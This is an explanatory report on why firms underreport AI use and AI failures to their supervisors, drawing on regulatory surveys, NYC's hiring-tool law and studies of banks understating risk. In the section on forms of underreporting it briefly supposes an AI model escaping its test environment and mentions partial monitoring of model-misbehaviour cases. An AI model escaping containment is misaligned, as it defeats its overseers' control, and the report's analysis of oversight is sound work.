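# Incentives for firms to conceal AI use from their supervisors

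## Why a firm might not tell its supervisor about AI

A supervisor is a public authority with continuing oversight of a firm, such as a bank examiner, a drug regulator, an aviation authority or a state office that receives reports of AI incidents. All of them depend on facts that the firm has and they lack. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how regulators gather information, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) point out that firms learn about their own risks through testing, complaints and daily operation, and that an agency usually pays more and waits longer to reproduce the same knowledge. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine, its laboratory repeated its tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful, because the better evidence was inside the industry.

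AI can widen the gap between what a firm knows and what its supervisor knows, because much AI use leaves no trace outside the firm. For example, customers don't see when a bank's staff draft credit memos with a language model, or when an AI company writes its software with a model it has never released. Telling the supervisor can also cost the firm money, which gives it a reason to disclose less than it knows.

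### How supervisors find things out

The law requires firms to report some information. California requires frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI systems, notes that the limit drops to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

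In an examination, the supervisor visits the firm, asks questions and reads documents. US banking regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. State agencies oversee about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions and documents that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, published its own framework in November, according to Jaeger (2026) in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*. The opening question can be "Where are you using AI?", according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026).

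In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a sector-wide survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they already used AI. But only 24% of the financial authorities in a Cambridge survey collect data on the industry's adoption of AI, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

Firms also volunteer information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reports from model developers and voluntary ones from the businesses that build on their models. Sometimes an employee reports to the authority when the firm will not. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programmes work better when they pay rewards, protect whistleblowers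 and allow anonymity.

### AI use and AI problems

A firm can withhold information about its AI use or about an AI problem. AI use covers whether, how much and for what purpose the firm uses AI. An AI problem is a failure, near miss or worrying finding that the firm knows of or could find. For example, a lender withholds its AI use if it never mentions that software ranks its loan applicants. It withholds a problem if it tells the examiner about the software but not that the rankings went wrong for a month.

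Firms tend to have different motives for hiding AI use than for hiding problems with it. A firm that keeps quiet about use probably fears restrictions, or rivals who would copy it, while a firm that hides a problem has more reason to fear fines and lawsuits. Problems are also more likely to be discovered, because customers hurt by a failure complain, whereas successful use inside an office gives nobody a reason to contact the authorities. A supervisor learns little about use from a duty to report incidents, since a firm with no incidents can comply fully without mentioning that it uses AI.

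### The firm's choice

Underreporting means telling the supervisor less than the firm knows or the supervisor asked for, whether or not that breaks a law. A firm that weighs only money will underreport when

**C > p × F + R**

Here C is the cost of reporting, p the chance that the supervisor finds out anyway, F the penalty for silence and R any reward for coming forward. F must include everything the firm loses if caught, including whatever it would have suffered had it reported. Some of these losses are informal. Coglianese and colleagues note that firms that return to the same agency for approvals can expect intensive scrutiny of later applications or deliberate delays in handling them. The core of the inequality comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which showed that a rule-breaker reports only if the sanction for reporting is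 no greater than the sanction for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Reporting AI use can hurt a firm in four ways. First, the supervisor may limit how the firm uses the AI. A supervisor that learns how a bank approves loans, for example, may order changes that wipe out the savings. Second, knowing what a firm can technically do helps regulators justify stricter rules later, and the firm cannot take the information back. Third, the firm may face penalties, because what it reports may itself be a violation. Fourth, the supervisor scrutinizes the firm more closely, with more questions and visits that take up staff time.

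Finally, a firm may fear that what it tells its supervisor will reach rivals, plaintiffs or the press. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to underreporting. US law lets firms withhold many confidential communications with their lawyers from opponents in court. But Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, report that courts disagree about whether a firm keeps that protection once it has shown the material to a regulator. If a firm includes such material in a candid report to its supervisor, a plaintiff might be able to use it in court.

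Suppose reporting an AI problem would cost a firm $4 million and bring no reward. The firm estimates a 10% chance of detection and a $20 million penalty if it stays silent. Silence then costs $2 million on average, half the cost of reporting, so the firm stays silent. If the other numbers stay fixed, this holds until the chance of detection reaches 20% or the penalty reaches $40 million.

Each of the usual remedies changes a different number. Suppose the 4 million consists of 0.5 million from limits on the AI's use, 1.5 million in penalties, 0.5 million from closer scrutiny and 1.5 million from leaks.

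| Remedy | How it works | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The supervisor keeps the report from rivals, plaintiffs and the press | The leaks in C | C falls to 2.5 million against 2 million for silence; the firm stays silent |
| Safe harbour | Authorities may not use the reported information or conduct against a firm that meets set conditions | The penalties in C | C falls to 2.5 million; the firm stays silent |
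| Self-reporting credit | A firm that reports its own violation before anyone catches it pays a reduced penalty | R | Halving the penalty makes R 0.75 million, so 4 million stands against 2.75 million; the firm stays silent |
| Inspection | The supervisor looks for itself | p | At a 25% chance of detection silence costs 5 million; the firm reports |

Confidentiality and a safe harbour together reduce C to 1 million, so the firm reports. Confidentiality and a credit that halves the penalty are also just enough. Inspection works alone in this example, but the supervisor has to pay for it, and a 25% chance of detection may not be achievable when the AI runs only inside the firm. A credit can never be worth more than the penalty it reduces, so it is a weak incentive for a firm that mainly fears a lawsuit or press coverage.

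None of the four does much to reduce the 0.5 million that comes from limits on the AI's use. A supervisor could promise never to act on what it learns, but then it would have little reason to ask.

Actual schemes mix these categories. The "safe harbor" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers reduced penalties or immunity to firms that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases.

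The inequality also leaves out the firm's competitors. Coglianese and colleagues model silence as a game between firms in the same industry, where one firm's disclosure can lead to regulation of them all. If both firms in a two-firm industry do best when both keep quiet, both will. But a firm that expects the other to disclose does better to disclose too, because its secret is likely to come out anyway and the stricter rules it hoped to avoid may follow whatever it does. Some firms even gain from disclosing, since a firm that can control a risk cheaply may welcome a rule that its rivals will struggle to meet. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for such firms before compelling disclosure.

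### Four forms of underreporting

The simplest way for a firm to conceal information is to say nothing. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to hand over their scientific studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to 25,000 dollars a day for each violation. When the Environmental Protection Agency waived penalties for five years for firms that came forward, companies produced 11,000 studies they had not previously disclosed. A firm can also disclose only part of what it knows. An agency notices when a firm doesn't reply at all, but Coglianese and colleagues observe that omission is extremely difficult to prove once the firm has sent something.

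A firm can also decide that a reporting requirement doesn't cover its case. A bank asked to list its AI systems might decide that its credit model is ordinary statistics. A developer might decide that a model's escape from its test environment fell just short of a critical safety incident. In both cases the firm knows the facts but relies on its interpretation of the rule. A supervisor that obtains the same facts can dispute that interpretation, although a vague definition gives the firm a respectable defence. More adversarial questioning may not help. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested that it makes an industry answer more narrowly.

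The third form is choosing not to look for problems. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to find out how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good news and withhold bad news. A duty to disclose removes that option, which makes the investigation less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for it. The audience in the model is consumers, not a supervisor, and the effect disappears where firms must compensate every victim regardless of fault. Still, the reasoning applies wherever bad news would hurt the firm more once the supervisor had it. It also suggests that a heavier penalty for hiding known problems could backfire by making it safer for firms not to know about them.

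Polinsky and Shavell write that requiring the tests would remove the difficulty if government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do it. For instance, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

AI developers have wide latitude over how much they monitor, whether or not they use it to avoid finding problems. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported, and *Deviant Machines* lists this as one of several known undercounts in the public record. The reason for partial coverage may just be cost, but the supervisor still doesn't learn of any cases in the unmonitored samples.

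The best evidence for the fourth form, not writing it down, comes from cyberattacks. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell them not to. One investigator said counsel asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, since otherwise "we would have to document all the screw ups." The lawyers mainly feared that plaintiffs would get hold of the report. The lack of a report also hurt the clients, whose technical staff had no document to show management when they asked for money to fix the weakness.

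These interviews cannot establish how common the practice is, and they were not about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says there is no reason to think AI will be immune, but this is a forecast. More encouragingly for supervisors, some lawyers in the interviews said they might ask for a full report when the client faced heavy regulatory scrutiny, to show the regulator that the client had responded properly.

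A firm that avoids looking for problems, or avoids writing them down, is hard to punish because it doesn't have to lie. To penalise a false statement, an authority has to show that the firm knew it was false. A firm that never ran the test can truthfully say that it knows of no failure. A firm whose investigators reported only by telephone can truthfully say that it has no written report; one lawyer found it easier to tell opponents "I'm sorry, we don't have one." An examiner may still learn what happened by interviewing staff, but people forget and change jobs. In the inequality, both p and F shrink. A supervisor can restore them by making the test or the record compulsory, so that the firm commits a violation if it doesn't have one.

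### Innocent causes

Firms also underreport unintentionally, sometimes because they do not know about all of their AI use. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) describes an employee who uploaded customer data to an AI app that the bank had not authorised. A bank unaware of such use could in good faith give an examiner an incomplete list of its AI systems. Firms that search can also miss things. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic's first scan for a set of four incidents missed one of them.

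In other cases the rule is unclear. Two careful compliance officers can disagree about whether a spreadsheet with a forecasting function is AI, or whether a failure that the firm's own controls caught counts as an incident. Even the 11,000 chemical studies may not all have been hidden deliberately. Some companies may have misread the duty or forgotten what was in their files, and the total does not separate them from any that hid studies.

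The difference between confusion and deliberate silence matters for the remedy, since no amount of credit for reporting will get a firm to report an AI problem it doesn't know about. Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, with firms reporting trivial matters as well as missing serious ones, whereas deliberate silence should be concentrated on the facts that are most damaging to reveal. Clearer definitions should reduce underreporting caused by confusion but do little about deliberate silence. Underreporting amounts to concealment only with evidence of intent, and the strongest evidence is a record that somebody in the firm knew about the problem, understood that the supervisor would want to know, and decided not to tell it.

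## What supervisors learn when they ask firms about AI use

Most financial authorities don't collect figures on how widely the firms they oversee use AI. The broadest evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to such firms, and 130 central banks and other authorities online between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the about 120 authorities that answered a question about the data they collect, 24% collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, 34% planned to start within two years, and 43% had no plan to. Fewer collected data on specific risks, with 18% covering firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers and 5% covering discrimination by AI systems.

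The figures may not represent authorities everywhere. The researchers recruited voluntary participants through partner organisations and LinkedIn. They warn that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If this was also true of authorities, the real share that collects data could be below 24%. Only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America, so the survey provides little evidence about the United States. An authority without industry-wide data may still ask individual banks about AI during examinations, as US regulators now do.

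Still, a firm's silence is hard to call concealment when the authority has never asked. More authorities are likely to ask soon. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

### What firms say when someone asks

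In the Cambridge survey, 81% of financial firms said they were adopting AI at some level. The researchers promised confidentiality and published only anonymised results, so firms had little reason to fear that a candid answer would reach their supervisor. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, reported a figure of 75% in 2024, up from 58% in 2022.

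The six-point gap cannot show how many firms will admit to AI use in confidence but not to a supervisor, because the Cambridge survey was global, recruited firms differently, and came about a year later, when more firms had adopted AI.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The other British count is more than three times as high, but differences in method could explain the gap without any firm having lied. The lower figure includes estate agents and other property businesses. Across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so a survey with more small firms will find lower adoption.

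*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on interviews and documents and gives no adoption rate. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed seven financial regulators, four banks and credit unions, six industry groups, three technology providers and several research and consumer organisations. It cautions that the interviews do not represent all companies that develop or use AI in finance.

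Officials at the bank regulators told GAO that they typically review a bank's AI use within a broader examination, if they identified it as relevant during planning. So an examiner needs some idea that the bank uses AI before deciding to review it, and that information often has to come from the bank.

Between 2019 and 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviewed AI at seven large banks. It found that they provided limited information on how they checked their AI for bias and compliance with fair lending law. The banks may have withheld information, or they may have had little to report. The Cambridge survey makes the second explanation plausible, since 65% of the firms that answered a question about bias said they did not monitor their AI models for it. But many of those firms were much smaller than the banks the OCC reviewed.

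### Why an honest count can be too low

AI has no agreed definition. GAO notes that most definitions involve machines doing tasks that people once thought required human intelligence, but that the line between AI and ordinary quantitative modelling is not always clear. Some regression techniques, which estimate how one quantity depends on others, could arguably count as AI, though they have been in use for decades.

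Firms also buy AI inside other companies' products. A third of the AI uses in the 2024 British survey came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. A bank that buys software to screen payments may not know that an update added machine learning to it, especially if the vendor treats its methods as a trade secret.

Some supervisors can ask vendors directly about AI use, but the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises US credit unions, has no authority to examine their technology suppliers. If a credit union doesn't know what is in its software, the agency therefore has no power to find out from the vendor. GAO suggested in 2015 that Congress consider granting the agency authority over these suppliers, and Congress had not done so by February 2025.

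The third gap is staff use of AI that the firm doesn't know about, like the unauthorised app in the data breach that Pape described. Banning such tools may make the count less accurate, because employees who keep using them then have a reason to hide it from their employer.

A hypothetical bank has ten AI tools. It built four itself, five came inside vendors' products, and the tenth is a chatbot that staff in one branch use without permission. If the compliance officer knows about only the first four and two of the vendors' tools, the bank reports six. An examiner who later finds all ten might suspect that the bank hid four, although the officer reported every tool he or she knew about.

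Firms are also unsure which rules apply to them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 333 firms how their AI was regulated and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 216 said both AI-specific and financial rules applied, and 193 said they were not currently subject to requirements on AI use, so at least 76 must have chosen both answers. Some may operate in several countries with different rules, but others were probably confused.

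### What it costs to call something a model

US bank supervisors have long asked banks about their "models", a category that overlaps with AI. Supervisory guidance from 2011 covered model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under that guidance, supervisors looked for sound development, testing, ongoing monitoring and independent validation, in which people who did not build the model check whether it works.

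Classifying a tool as a model creates more work for a bank. Suppose a lending team wants to launch a tool that predicts which borrowers will repay. If the tool counts as a model, the bank will normally enter it in an inventory, document its design and have someone validate it before first use. Staff must then keep comparing its predictions with what borrowers do. If the team can plausibly describe the tool as a calculator or a workflow aid, it can skip much of this work and launch sooner. The lending team may therefore gain from avoiding the label, and the staff who answer the examiner may simply repeat what the team told them.

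Banks can also acknowledge that a model is AI but play down its risk. In its review of seven large banks, the OCC found that some had classified their AI and machine learning models as low risk, so the banks might evaluate them less often and govern them less strictly. GAO doesn't report that any bank chose the low rating to save effort. The OCC made recommendations but issued no "matters requiring attention", its formal notices of problems that a bank must fix.

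On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly.

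The result is a poor match between "model" and "AI", as these hypothetical tools show.

| Tool | Is it a model under the 2026 guidance? | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up loan balances | No | No |
| Credit score based on a regression | Yes | Arguable |
| Machine learning system that flags fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that drafts credit memos | Outside the guidance | Yes |
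| Program that starts payments under fixed rules | No | Arguable |

An examiner who asked only for the bank's list of models could miss the last two tools. The payment program might be the riskiest of the five. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

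The new guidance also gives banks less reason to avoid calling a tool a model. It is not binding, and regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the guidance does not require a bank to put a chatbot through the process that would have created a record for the examiner to read.

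Regulators have begun to fill this gap. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says that when regulators replaced the guidance, they also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On November 4, the OCC followed with a framework for examiners, which covers such systems but does not create supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

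The framework also replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC defines the new term to include "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies", but a bank can't list promise or potential in an inventory. A compliance officer who takes "super intelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, as it usually does, could honestly answer that the bank has none.

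### New York City's hiring law

The consequences of an unclear boundary are easiest to see outside finance. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

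The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For example, if it advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Publishing a ratio that low could lead to lawsuits and bad press, so an employer has a reason to prefer that the law not apply.

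Employers make the first decision about whether New York City's law on AI in hiring applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. An employer whose software ranks 500 applicants might argue that a recruiter still makes the choice, even if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, said that the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

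*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), which Metcalf co-authored, is the main study of compliance. 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The missing audits don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit may not use a hiring tool, or may use one but believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, which is possible given that the researchers described reading some of the notices as "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating". Or it may be violating the law. Outsiders can't tell these four cases apart, so finding no audit doesn't show whether an employer complied, which is what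 *Null Compliance* means by its title.

The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because an employer can commission an audit and see the result before deciding whether it thinks the law applies. Employers with bad results may be more likely to decide that they are exempt.

The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, could in principle ask employers for the missing facts. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes how New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, assessed the agency's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

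The 17 are still only potential violations, and there is no reason to think that the 32 companies represent all employers in the city. The comparison is more informative about detection, because one set of reviewers found many more potential problems than the other at the same companies. An employer that expected a visit from the reviewers who found fewer had little to fear. The agency has since promised more active enforcement.

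More active enforcement will help less if the agency still has to work out for itself who uses a hiring tool. The city could instead require every large employer to file a short statement that lists its hiring software and explains why the law does or doesn't cover each product. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and an employer that left out a tool it knew about would have made a false statement to its supervisor. Most of the paperwork would fall on employers with nothing to hide.

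### Firms that claim more AI than they have

Firms often have an incentive to exaggerate their AI use to investors and customers rather than conceal it. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, examined the AI disclosures and governance of about 30 investment advisers. Officials told GAO that several of the advisers had misrepresented their use of AI. The SEC brought at least eight enforcement actions related to AI in 2023 and 2024, some over false claims of using it.

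In one case, the SEC found that Delphia, a Toronto-based investment adviser, had claimed between 2019 and 2023 to use AI and machine learning that drew on its clients' data to guide investments, when it had no such capability. Delphia agreed in March 2024 to pay $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

A firm could in theory boast to investors about its AI and play it down to its examiner. Supervisors can check for this with little effort by comparing the firm's answers with its advertisements, job postings and reports to shareholders, but a mismatch doesn't show which version is false. A bank that advertises "AI-powered lending" and then tells its examiner that it has no AI in lending may be hiding a system, or its marketing department may have called an old formula AI.

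Exaggeration could affect surveys as well. A manager who wants the firm to look modern might report a small trial as adoption, even on a confidential questionnaire. Honest undercounting lowers an adoption figure while exaggeration raises it, and the total doesn't show how large either effect is.

### How much is deliberate

The incentive to underreport AI use is clear, but none of these sources measures how often firms act on it. The Cambridge and British surveys record what firms chose to say. The SEC's examiners caught firms overstating their AI use, and the Comptroller's team didn't establish what the 17 potential violators knew or intended. To measure concealment, someone would have to compare what firms told their supervisor with an independent record, such as software logs or vendors' customer lists. Outside researchers can rarely do this for banks, because what a bank tells its examiner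 is confidential.

A supervisor could roughly estimate how much AI use firms conceal by sending the same questions to two randomly chosen groups of firms and asking one group to answer by name and the other anonymously. Because the groups are random, a clearly higher rate of reported AI use in the anonymous group would suggest that firms hold back when the supervisor can identify them. The test would miss any use that firms don't know about, and firms that doubted the promise of anonymity would hold back in both groups.

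Researchers have had more success detecting when banks skew the risk estimates they give their supervisors, because those estimates can be checked against later losses.

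## Banks' internal risk models

A bank funds itself mostly with money it owes to depositors and other creditors. The rest comes from its shareholders, and regulators call it capital or equity. Capital absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, so regulators set a minimum and raise it for banks with riskier assets. They let large banks estimate much of that risk themselves. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so it has a reason to understate its risk.

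### How a lower estimate saves capital

Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, regulators sorted assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights. A corporate loan had a weight of 100% whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer riskier borrowers within a category, because their loans paid more interest but required no extra capital.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, lets banks with approved models calculate risk weights from their own estimates. The most important estimate is the borrower's probability of default within the next year. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) shows that for an average large corporate loan, lowering this estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the weight from about 90% to 75%. If the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount, this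 reduces the capital required for a $100 million loan from $7.2 million to $6 million.

A supervisor approves each model before the bank may use it, but has trouble checking the results. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. A single default is also weak evidence that a model's estimate was wrong, since a borrower with a true default probability of 0.8% will sometimes default.

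### Value-at-risk and trading losses

Trading is easier to check, because a bank knows its gains and losses every day. Banks summarise the risk of their trading with value-at-risk, an amount they expect their losses to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. A day when it loses more than that is called a violation. An accurate model should produce two or three violations in a year of about 250 trading days.

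Regulators set the capital requirement by scaling the one-day figure up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by the square root of ten, and then multiplying the result by at least three. At a multiplier of three, a value-at-risk of $10 million requires about $95 million of capital. If the bank reports $8 million instead, it needs about $76 million and immediately saves about $19 million.

The penalty for a low estimate comes later, if at all. A bank with up to four violations in a year keeps the multiplier of three. From the fifth violation the multiplier rises, reaching four at the tenth, and the bank has to convince its supervisor that the model is sound. In the first section's inequality, C is the extra capital that an honest report requires today, and F is the higher requirement and closer scrutiny that follow if enough bad days expose the low estimate. A bank short of capital may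 gain from the delay alone, because it may be able to raise money more cheaply by the time the penalty arrives.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks respond to this incentive. It used 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, and compared each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with the number of days in that quarter when its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk (violations). A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. The number of violations therefore depends on how accurately the bank reports its risk, regardless of how much risk it takes.

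When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more violations in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 violations per quarter. This estimate controls for permanent differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues calculate that a bank with equity that much lower reported a value-at-risk about 20% too low.

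The penalty schedule allowed a second test. A bank with four or more violations in the past three quarters will probably pass the limit of four for the year anyway, so it has less to lose from another. Banks with four to eight recent violations averaged 2.38 violations in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Some of that gap could reflect bad models, because a bank with eight violations probably has a worse model than a bank with none. But the gap was similar among banks closer to the threshold. Those with four to seven violations averaged 2.48, and those with two or three averaged 0.50. The evidence is thin because the group with four to eight violations had only 24 observations.

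### Different estimates for the same borrower

For loans, researchers can compare what different banks report about the same borrower. Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II made this possible. Banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, a bank estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

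When two banks lend to the same company, their estimates of the chance that it will default within a year should be close. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates using the German central bank's loan records for 2008 to 2012, which covered 45 banks that had adopted the model-based approach. Some loans were already under the model-based rules, so their estimates counted towards the bank's capital requirement, while others were still waiting for approval, so theirs didn't. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. At the median default probability, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

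The difference also appears across all of these banks' loans. They reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the model-based rules and 2.6% for the others. But the loans with the lower estimates defaulted slightly more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year against 1.9% to 2.6%. They also carried higher interest rates, averaging 8.8% against 7.9%, so whoever set the rates seems to have noticed risk that was missing from the reports. The researchers inferred the interest rates from repayment records for a smaller sample. When they compared loans to the same firm, they described the rates under the model-based rules as similar or higher.

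Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital for their model-based loans if they had used actual default rates.

Plosser and Santos studied 14,870 syndicated loans, which are large loans shared by several banks, made by 15 banks in the United States from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they took the median of the banks' default estimates and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

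Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. If a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Over whole portfolios, the gap between banks with weak and strong capital positions was as large as one percentage point. The banks with plenty of capital may have been too cautious, so this comparison can't show whose estimates were right. The German study includes data on actual defaults, which makes it possible to check the estimates.

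### Could the models just be wrong?

Poor modelling skill doesn't explain why banks' errors lean towards lower capital requirements, because it should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low. In Germany, skill should even have worked against this pattern. Supervisors approved the more reliable models first, and these were better at identifying which borrowers would default, yet it was their estimates that were too low.

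Optimism is harder to rule out, because a bank that believes its borrowers are safe will report low risk and may also see no need for much capital. To test this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and found that banks still reported lower risk when their capital ratios were lower. They also looked at the interest rates set by each loan's lead bank. Among lead banks with less capital, the reported default probabilities explained less of the variation in those rates. This suggests that these banks priced loans using information they had left out of their estimates.

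The financial crisis could explain the trading results without any intent to mislead, because a bank unprepared for 2008 could have lost equity and had a bad model at the same time. The link between low equity and violations held when Begley and colleagues dropped 2007, when markets first turned, and in a separate test that controlled for each bank's earlier violations. But when they removed the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and kept their other controls, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The trading study is therefore mainly evidence about how banks report in a crisis, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

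Both loan studies start from the fact that a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital when the borrower is safe. Behn and colleagues expected banks to underreport risk most for safe borrowers, and found that they did. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same capital on a risky borrower, so they expected low-capital banks to lower their estimates more for risky borrowers, and found this too. The results may be compatible, because the first study measured proportional gaps and the second measured percentage points. But if the theory can accommodate either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive.

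Large disagreements between banks' risk estimates are not enough to show underreporting. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large US banks' estimates for the same loans and found that only a few banks set default probabilities consistently above or below the median bank. Many did differ consistently on how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. For an identical portfolio, these differences meant that the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Yet Plosser and Santos found no link between loss estimates and a bank's capital ratio. Banks may honestly disagree about losses because some are better than others at recovering money from a bankrupt borrower.

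The studies make pure model error unlikely, but they don't establish concealment, because none has records of what bankers knew or intended. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud. They found no significant drop in the estimate when a bank moved an existing borrower to the new rules, whereas one might expect a drop if somebody had simply lowered the numbers. The gap was larger for loans that banks made after the reform. Staff may have become less inclined to enter negative impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, into the model once those impressions raised the bank's capital requirements.

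### Choosing a convenient method

A bank can also lower its reported risk without entering anything false, by choosing a method that tends to give lower figures. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected data on how banks calculate value-at-risk. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the length of the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk although their actual risk was higher.

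A bank can lower its estimated risk through its choice of historical data. Suppose markets have been turbulent for six months after several calm years. The turbulent months make up half of one year of data but only an eighth of four years, so the estimated risk will usually be lower if the bank uses four years. A supervisor might even welcome the longer history because it seems more thorough. In an earlier paper on the same question, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019), in *Risk Modelling*, found that using more history than the rules required could help distressed banks report a lower or less accurate value-at-risk.

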